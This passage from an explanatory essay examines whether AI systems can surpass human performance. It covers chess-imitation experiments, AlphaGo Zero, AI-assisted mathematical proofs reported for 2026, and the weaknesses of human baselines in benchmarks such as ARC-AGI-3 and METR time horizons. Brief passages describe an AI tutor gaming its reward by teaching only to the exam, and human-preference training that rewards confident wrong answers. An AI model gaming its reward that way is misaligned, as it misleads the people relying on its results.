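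Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games between players rated 1000 or below, and two others on games with limits of 1300 and 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules. Each model's rating came from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

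At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always chooses the move it rates most likely, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. A 500-point rating lead gives an expected score of roughly 95%, so the model limited to 1000 was much stronger than anyone whose games it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move tends to be a sensible one.

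The model limited to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who does so. The stronger players also chose less varied moves, which leaves fewer differences to average out. Pooling can't supply knowledge that the whole group lacks, and it makes a shared error worse. If each of the three judges were right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 35 per cent of the time.

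Pooling would also discard rare insights. If one physicist in a thousand has the right theory, a model at low temperature will give the theory held by the other 999. Zhang and colleagues accept that their experiment provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. The experiment does refute the claim that a model can never beat its teachers, but even its best chess models were far weaker than the best human players.

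### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky's post argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer chooses 89 and 97 and multiplies them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to work out which primes come next. Dividing by each prime in turn would find the answer on the twenty-fourth attempt. If the primes had 300 digits each, the writer's computer could still multiply them in a moment, but no published method could factor the product in a reasonable time.

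Much ordinary writing has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may have been unable to predict. A writer can spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Even mistakes can be hard to predict, and a model that learns to predict exactly which mistakes a person would make isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person.

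The training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, and nobody concludes from this that people can only think about what they have already seen.

Yudkowsky's critics in the comments mostly accept that prediction doesn't inherently stop at the human level. But one points out that rewarding an ability doesn't mean a model will acquire it. Training also rewards factoring 600-digit numbers, and no language model learns to do that from web pages. How capable a model becomes depends on its size, its data and what its design can represent.

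Another objection is that a model might have an ability and not use it. If a model could write better physics than any physicist, doing so would count as a prediction error, because nobody in the training data wrote that way. A perfect predictor asked to continue a weak student's essay would write at the student's level. Developers would need some other method to bring out the better physics.

A commenter sets out a different argument, made by Yann LeCun. A model trains on text by people, but when it writes, it builds on its own words. Each small error takes it further from its training text, and it continues as if the error were correct. If each word carried a 0.1 per cent risk of a fatal error, a thousand-word answer would avoid one only 37 per cent of the time (0.999<sup>1000</sup>). The calculation assumes that the model never recovers. People also make errors as they write, but they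 notice many and correct them. A model can do the same if it learns to check its work or if something outside it reports the error.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning provides that outside check. Developers reward a system for the result rather than for doing what people did, so it can find methods that nobody showed it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, is still one of the clearest examples of a machine surpassing people without learning from them. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and random moves. Before each move, it used its neural network to look ahead, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training adjusted the network to prefer the moves that the search had found and to predict the winner more accurately. Each improvement to the network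 made the next search better. After three days and nearly five million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. That network predicted people's moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to learn. Because the design was the same, the difference came from what DeepMind had trained each network to do.

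Mathematics and programming allow a similar approach, because a computer can check the answer. A program can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean, and programmers can check code by running tests. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and then make the steps in its successful attempts more likely. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, a batch of a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one success to learn from. If it never succeeds, it learns nothing, so imitation remains useful even for a machine that will surpass people, because learning from human proofs makes its first attempts good enough for some of them to work.

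David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalised the lesson in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, because human data cannot contain discoveries that people have not made. They cite AlphaProof, part of the system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. Outside mathematics, they suggest rewards such as exam results for an AI tutor or resting heart rate for a fitness adviser.

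In *Entry #3*, Gerard Sans accuses the essay of dismissing serious problems and relying on speculative terms. The criticism seems fairer for tutoring than for mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. A pupil's exam result depends on much besides the tutor, and an AI tutor could raise it by teaching only what is in the exam.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is also where machines have most clearly exceeded what people had achieved. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Larger releases followed in the autumn.

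On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, a normal rate of error for new mathematics.

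One of the results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered it "complete science fiction". Human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

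Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly bounds how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean.

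A program can check those lines, but people still have to check that the statement at the top matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas differ only in their signs, but a computer can find the determinant of a grid with 50 rows in roughly 50<sup>3</sup>, or 125,000, steps,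 while the best general methods for the permanent need more than 2<sup>50</sup>, about a thousand trillion. The new proofs show that no method based on addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that stays within a fixed power of the grid's size.

Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) describes a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI released on 24 November. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with a fixed supply of steel and labour. For earlier efficient methods, the guaranteed maximum number of arithmetic steps depended partly on how many digits the numbers had. For the new algorithm, it depends only on how many products and limits there are.

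djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, takes the top 100, and counts how many mathematicians or machines resolved in each period. Thirty-two fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent rate is 16 times the best earlier one.

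The ranking makes it harder to choose a flattering list of problems afterwards, though companies had good reason to aim their models at famous ones. The count also includes solutions by people who had a lot of help from AI. Neither point comes close to explaining a sixteenfold increase, since mathematicians already wanted to solve famous problems.

Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

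These results refute the claim that learning from people limits a machine to what people can do. Pooling can't explain them as it explains the chess experiment, because no majority of writers had the right proof. Human ideas still contributed to the results. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's model had used one of his favourite techniques, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The technique appeared in the solutions of two problems that "could not be farther apart". Mathematicians also work largely by applying known techniques to new problems, so the model's use of one doesn't undermine the claim that it surpassed them.

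### How much of the credit belongs to the machines

It is harder to judge how good a machine is at mathematics without human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list reasons for caution about announced solutions, including four from the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost. People may have guided the search, and parts of the solution may already have been in the literature.

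To avoid most of these issues, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom had chosen them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each system worked alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to produce a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 per cent), and the other systems solved none.

The low score doesn't contradict the autumn's results, because OpenAI's model also failed on more than 90% of its 4,000 problems. A system that rarely succeeds can still solve hundreds of problems if it is cheap enough to run on thousands. Two out of 68 is also more than mathematicians had managed, since they had not yet solved any of those problems. But the test suggests that a public model on a small budget in 2026 could not be relied on to solve a given hard problem.

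The Riemann proof isn't a clean comparison between a machine and a person either. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found it without Alpöge's sense of where to look, or whether Alpöge would have found it without Claude. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are better evidence about machines because AI systems wrote them, although people chose the problem.

### When people are the only judges

Lean allowed Claude to succeed with a proof too long for a person to check. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). A referee who read 40 pages a day would need 17 years to finish it. If the reward had depended on a referee's approval, a correct proof of this length would have received none.

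Many tasks have no equivalent of Lean. For essays, advice and explanations, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, to predict those choices. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. If judges can't tell a good answer from a brilliant one, they choose each half the time, and the two get equal scores. The model then has no reason to become brilliant. If 60 per cent of judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a careful right one, the wrong answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training makes the model worse.

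Silver and Sutton argue that rewarding a system according to human raters' judgments puts a ceiling on its performance, because the system can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue. For example, in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first thought one of AlphaGo's moves was a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the strongest of the match. A system rewarded for pleasing those commentators would have learned to avoid it.

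A machine that learns from people's judgements is limited by what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they can do themselves. Most diners can't cook as well as a great chef, but they can tell that the chef's food is better than their own. A machine that learned from diners' ratings could therefore become a better cook than any of them, and perhaps better than any chef, as long as people could still taste the improvement. The limit is more serious where judging work takes nearly as much skill as producing it, as with a plan for reforming a health service.

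Some indirect evidence suggests that models improve less when success is harder to check. The results of Jaffe and Sherburn's test with a hidden scoring rule fit this pattern, but the test was too small to rule out chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive models were less accurate, which is also what we would expect if listeners can't easily check what they hear.

Computer security shows a similar gap between finding something and finding something important. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) reports that the discovery of software flaws has sped up, but less for the more severe ones. Lists of flaws that attackers have used are growing much more slowly than lists of known flaws. AI may be finding many unimportant flaws. Programmers may also be fixing the important ones before anyone can exploit them, in which case the slower growth would be a success.

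Readable proofs may be the best place to look for the limit in future. A model can now prove theorems that people couldn't, and people still judge whether an explanation helps them understand. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson argues for keeping human understanding at the centre of mathematics, because people who grasp the new ideas could use them elsewhere. The Riemann proof may be unreadable because models explain poorly, or because no short explanation exists. If someone later finds a 50-page version, poor explanation will look like the more likely reason.

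Judges can also improve by taking more time, dividing a long answer into parts, or using another AI system to look for errors. A second system helps most when people can verify the errors it reports, such as an invented quotation or an incorrect sum. It helps less when its objection is that a whole plan is unwise, because the judges then have to decide which system to believe.

Developers can sometimes avoid human judgement by waiting for the result. A city could try an AI system's plan for its schools and see whether pupils do better five years later. The result would be real, though disputed. But the system would get only one result every five years, while AlphaGo Zero had nearly five million game results in three days.

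## Whether human performance can be measured well enough to compare

A claim that a machine has matched or passed people is only as reliable as the human score it is based on, called a human baseline. Researchers choose whom to recruit, how much to pay them, how long to give them and which tools to allow, then average their results. Each choice can change the baseline, sometimes by enough to change whether the machine scores higher.

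*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for questions about pictures. A hundred online participants chose between two answers to each question. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist of a scene, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after seeing the picture.

| | Picture for 80 milliseconds | Picture for as long as they liked |
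|---|---|---|
| Question only after the picture | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before the picture too | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen of them beat people who glimpsed the picture without knowing the question, but only six beat people who knew the question and took their time.

A model receives the question together with the picture, so the bottom right cell gives the fairest comparison, and Kang and colleagues recommend those conditions as the standard. But people can do better than 81 per cent. One of the ten benchmarks they drew on asks about tiny details in large photographs. Participants saw each photograph at a fixed size and got at most 61 per cent of those questions right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The benchmark's creators had reported a human score of 99 per cent on the full set.

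Readers can rarely find out the conditions under which a published human score was obtained. Of 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit.

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which Wei also worked on, lists several pervasive faults, including small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different questions for people and machines, and no estimate of uncertainty. Suppose 20 people average 70 per cent on a test and their scores typically differ from that average by 15 points. The true average for people like them could easily be between 63 and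 77, so a model that scored 75 might not have beaten it, even though it scored higher than the sample's average.

Baselines also age, as happened when ForecastBench compared the machines of 2026 with superforecasters' predictions from 2024.

Some differences between how people and machines are tested are easy to fix. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes giving both the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to disclose any differences between the human and machine tests. But it isn't always clear what would count as the same conditions for a person and a machine.

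### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which is behind Chollet's ARC puzzles, released a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out by trying actions what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes in more detail than most benchmarks do how it made its human baseline.

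ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants had 90 minutes to play a series of games, with at most 30 minutes for each, and earned $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they solved. Nobody mentioned AI to them. The bonus unintentionally led a few participants to rush through the session, abandoning hard games to collect easy ones. The foundation left their results out, which is reasonable but removes some of the variation in how people behave.

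Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two finished it. The slogan that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten finished each one, not that most people could. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If only three of the ten completed a level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the second most efficient of the ten.

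A machine that takes *a* actions on a level where the baseline is *h* scores

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>,

up to a cap, and later levels count for more. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25 per cent. On the online forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, complains that this guarantees a high human score and punishes anything below it. The criticism seems fair if anyone reads 100 per cent as the score of an ordinary person. Someone who never finished a game, or who finished it slowly, would score much less. But it hardly affects the early results, because the best model at release scored 0.5 per cent.

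By September the position had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes mostly from the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard set-up, the model kept only its written notes from one move to the next. In the other, which uses OpenAI's features, it also kept its earlier reasoning, and the software condensed the record when it grew too long. The model used different amounts of reasoning for the two scores, but with both set-ups at the maximum reasoning setting the gap was nearly as large, at 62.7 against 98.6 per cent.

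The standard set-up gives every company's model the same simple interface, so nobody can gain an advantage from special software. That makes it the fairest way to compare models with one another, but it may be unfair for comparing them with people. Participants in the human test had no notepad, but they did remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who lost their train of thought after every move and had only brief notes to go on would surely play worse too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July.

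With its reasoning preserved, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. By this measure it had passed the people who finished, but the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per game for participants before bonuses. The score also excludes the time a player spends thinking before each move, which a time limit restricted for people but not for the model.

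The benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models from one another. On ARC Prize's November leaderboard, GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent, and the newest leading models from Google and Anthropic scored 99 and 98.

### Being right every time

An average can also hide how often a machine fails at something easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and words each in four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on single tries. They averaged 86 per cent on a stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in total.

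People never took the strict test, so we can't conclude that they are more reliable than machines, even though the questions are easy for them. Four people answered one version of each question once, without a calculator or the internet, and were right 90.8 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21 per cent of the time (0.908<sup>16</sup>).

That figure is calculated rather than measured, and people would probably beat it by an unknown amount, because errors usually cluster on particular questions. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries, predicts 70 per cent, but the model scored 92.4. Repeated tries also test a person differently, because a person would remember the first answer and repeat it, right or wrong. A better comparison would give people and models each of the four versions once.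 People might still learn from one version to the next, but they would have to answer four separate questions.

Even the figure of 90.8 per cent overstates human performance. People scored 80.3 per cent on the original 315 questions. Kelly and colleagues then removed every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and others that had faults. Some of the increase follows automatically from this filter. Suppose every person had an 80 per cent chance on every question. All four would be right on 41 per cent of the questions and exactly three on another 41 per cent. Keeping only those questions would raise the recorded score to 87.5 per cent, although they were no easier than the rest and a new group of people would still average 80 per cent on them.

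The filter for models did the opposite, keeping a question only if at least one of several models had failed it. Both filters favoured people, yet the best models still did better than people on single tries. The exam is good evidence that models fail at some surprisingly easy things, which is what Kelly and colleagues designed it to find, but it provides no evidence that people are more consistent.

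### One scale for the whole world

All these baselines depend on who took the test. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Peter Romero and colleagues propose to remove that dependence by rating each question according to how much of the world's population could answer it. If a share *p* would succeed, the question's level is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, each extra level means that a tenth as many people succeed. (In places the paper adds half a level to every question, which leaves the gaps between questions unchanged.)

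If 1 per cent of people can answer a question about organic chemistry, its level is −log<sub>10</sub>(0.01) = 2. If researchers try it only on chemistry graduates and 40 per cent succeed, they would put its level at −log<sub>10</sub>(0.4) ≈ 0.4. Both results could be correct, for instance if such graduates made up 2.5 per cent of the world's population and nobody else knew the answer. A machine that answers the question would then seem ordinary when compared with the graduates, even though few people overall could do the same. A common scale would at least stop people from confusing the two levels.

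Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues collected results from five existing sources and used language models to estimate how the whole world would perform. The sources included the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, the TIMSS tests of schoolchildren, the ICAR reasoning tests and a two-minute test of British adults aged 40 to 69. In one PISA question, for example, pupils calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that relates his steps per minute to the length of his pace. In the PISA sample, 19 per cent answered correctly. The model receives the question, that figure and a description of the pupils, and estimates what percentage of all living people would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting.

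To check this step, Romero and colleagues gave the models the score of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the score of the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. The table compares the models' estimates with a baseline that uses the subgroup's score unchanged. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the true scores.

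| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, unchanged score | Correlation, language models | Correlation, unchanged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 points | 7 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 points | 13 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

The language models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS they barely reduced the error at best, and they made the correlation worse. The correlation also varied between groups of countries. It was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the estimates carried almost no information about which questions were hard. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. That predictability is of some use to a researcher studying Australia, but the method is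 supposed to estimate what most people can do, and most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

Even the good results on ICAR show only that a model can estimate a whole sample's performance from part of that sample. Most people in the sample were students, and about three-quarters lived in the United States. Nobody has checked an estimate for the world's population against a sample of that population.

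The logarithm also magnifies errors on hard questions. Overestimating a true share of 50 per cent by three percentage points lowers the level only from 0.30 to 0.28, but the same error on a true share of 1 per cent lowers it from 2 to 1.4. The scale is therefore least reliable for rare abilities, which matter most for judging the best current models.

Finally, "the whole world" includes babies and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, so matching the world's average is easier than it sounds. This is harmless if the scale is used only for measurement, but calling a machine "above human level" because it beat that average would be misleading.

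The proposal still improves on comparing a machine with whichever graduate students were available, because it makes the reference population explicit. Testing a few dozen questions on representative samples in countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil would show how far the language models' estimates can be trusted, and would cost little compared with training a model.

### Whether a human test means the same for a machine

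Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that human tests lose their meaning when given to machines, even if the sample of people is perfect. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Psychologists choose test questions by studying how people answer them. A statement stays in a test of extraversion because people who agree with it also tend to agree with the others and to behave in outgoing ways. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has established these links for language models. Without them, a score can easily mislead. Personality tests include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and reverse the score for the second. A chatbot that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 for the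 first statement and 2 for the second, an average of 3. Human averages are also close to 3, so the chatbot seems to have a normal personality, although it would have given the same answers to any statements.

The formal requirement is called measurement invariance. Let *X* be the answers to a test, *ξ* the underlying trait and *g* the group that someone belongs to. A test is invariant if

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

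for every group and every level *y* of the trait, where *F* is the distribution of answers. In other words, once you know how much of the trait someone has, knowing their group tells you nothing more about how they will answer. If two groups with equal ability find different questions hard, the test isn't invariant, and equal totals can stand for different abilities.

Humanity's First Exam provides some evidence that people and models find different questions hard. People scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following questions (76 per cent) and highest on picture questions (84 per cent), while models scored highest on the mathematical ones (98 per cent) and lowest on pictures (83 per cent). The models' figures come from the smaller, filtered set, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Kelly and colleagues also picked questions that made models fail, which may exaggerate the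 contrast, but the reversal is what Sühr and colleagues would expect.

Romero and colleagues partly answer this with a scale that describes questions. If one person in a hundred can answer a question, that remains true whether or not a machine can answer it too. They also rate questions on 18 separate dimensions, such as logical reasoning and attention, so they don't reduce a machine's ability to one number. They compare the scale to horsepower, which can measure the power of a light bulb as well as a mill.

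This defends the unit, but not every conclusion people want to draw from it. Very few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, so the task would sit high on the scale, and a calculator does it instantly. We could correctly say that the calculator did something perhaps one person in a million can do, but we could not infer that it would manage easier mathematical tasks, such as deciding which sum a shopping problem calls for. A person who passes a hard question will usually pass easier ones of the same kind, but someone has to show that this holds for machines too. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that people's and machines' errors are correlated when researchers choose a good measure of difficulty. So the two groups partly disagree about facts, and the answer may vary from one ability to another.

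Passing the bar exam is a reasonable sign that a person can be trusted with legal work, because people who know that much law seldom invent cases. Language models have passed it, but Sühr and colleagues report that a judge sanctioned three American lawyers for citing cases that AI had made up. The exam score was accurate but didn't predict the behaviour that clients care about. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, which takes its structure from human intelligence tests, is open to the same objection.

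Sühr and colleagues propose that researchers develop tests specifically for AI, based on traits along which models actually differ. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) supports the case for better tests of any kind, citing a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. But an AI-specific test can't show an employer whether a machine does a job as well as the current staff. The employer can check that directly with a test that consists of the work itself, whether or not the machine shares a trait with the staff.

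### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR records how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR found that models' time horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes is

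1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *h* is the horizon and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1. The model succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of the four-hour tasks. A "one-hour horizon" therefore doesn't mean that the model can be relied on for an hour's work. In this example, it fails one time in five at something a person finishes in a quarter of an hour.

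The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. This was true on average for METR's tasks, but it needn't be true for other tasks. A computer can almost instantly copy a document that would take a person all day to copy out, yet it may miss a customer's sarcasm that a person would notice in a second.

How long a task takes also depends on who is timed. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor five hours could therefore take a maintainer one hour, or even 17 minutes. A model with a five-hour horizon measured on contractors could thus replace five hours of a newcomer's work but much less of an expert's. Romero and colleagues welcome the horizon measure because it puts progress in units that people understand, but add that the sample of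 people is very specific.

Human performance on long tasks is also expensive to measure. Timing ten engineers on a month-long project costs ten months of salary, and some of them will fail or give up. Finding the limits of the best models now requires tasks of about that length, so measuring human performance is becoming more expensive as the need for it grows.

### Testing people and machines together

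Most people who use AI at work collaborate with it rather than compete with it or hand everything over to it. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to measure how much more people achieve with a system than without it. They would keep machine-only tests as a cheap first check, use simulated people to try out designs, and save trials with real people for systems close to release.

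The proposed first trial would use real problems from open-source software. Some programmers would work alone, some would work with AI in real time, and others would hand work to the AI and review it later. In a fourth, essential condition, the AI would work alone. Suppose programmers solve 50 per cent of the problems alone, the AI solves 70 per cent alone, and the two together solve 65 per cent. Without the AI-only condition, the trial would show a gain of 15 points but would not show that the programmers were making the AI's results worse.

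Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which making an AI more accurate could reduce a human-AI team's performance, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. In another study they cite, people and AI assessed medical evidence better together than either did alone. No one could have predicted either result by testing only the people or only the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also have a political reason for the change. They think benchmarks that reward beating people steer developers towards replacing workers, much as Brynjolfsson fears. Someone could reject that argument and still want the trials, because tests of whether a model helps a novice make a weapon already measure a person and a machine together.

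The approach still has the problems of human baselines, because the trial needs people working alone, and it matters who they are, what they earn and how long they have. It also adds a source of variation, since some people are much better than others at working with AI. A team's score could rise because the model improved or because its users had practised. Kulveit and colleagues think measuring this skill at working with AI is a good place to start.

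They would also test programmers without AI before and after the sessions. The programmers' unaided score will rise if working with the AI teaches them something, but it may fall if they come to depend on it. If it falls, the next machine will be compared with a lower human baseline and could look better even if it hasn't improved.

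## Whether the standard moves, and why

The human level can move in two ways. People change their minds about which abilities count as intelligence, and they get better or worse at the tasks researchers use to compare them with machines. A machine that never changed could therefore reach the human level one year and miss it the next.

### Chess and Tesler's theorem

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which AI kept losing credit for its successes. Once a program worked well, other fields absorbed it as ordinary software, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. This happened with both printed-text recognition and speech recognition. Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that people dismiss a piece of intelligence as mere computation as soon as somebody understands how to produce it.

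The best-known statement of the idea that the standard moves is Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler and popularly quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later gave the original wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." His wording is about intelligence itself, while the popular version is only about what gets called AI, and a spell-checker works equally well whether or not anyone calls it that. If people reason as Tesler's wording describes, no machine can ever reach the human level, because each ability a machine gains stops counting as intelligence.

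Chess is the standard example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he concluded instead that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites Hofstadter for the argument that people change what counts as real intelligence to keep humans distinct, which his own change of view on chess illustrates.

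But the change of mind was reasonable. Hofstadter had predicted that a machine that was a chess champion could also do much else, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. Anyone who still treated chess as a sign of general intelligence after that would have been ignoring the evidence.

### The Turing test in 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a three-way version of Turing's game with 284 people, some of them students in San Diego and the rest recruited through an online platform. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A judge who guessed would take the machine for the person half the time. In some games, the researchers told the model to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

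| System | Played a character | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played a persona, judges correctly identified the human only 27 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000 judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, so the model easily met his standard, though about 25 years later than he expected. Yet the result barely made the news, according to Scientific American.

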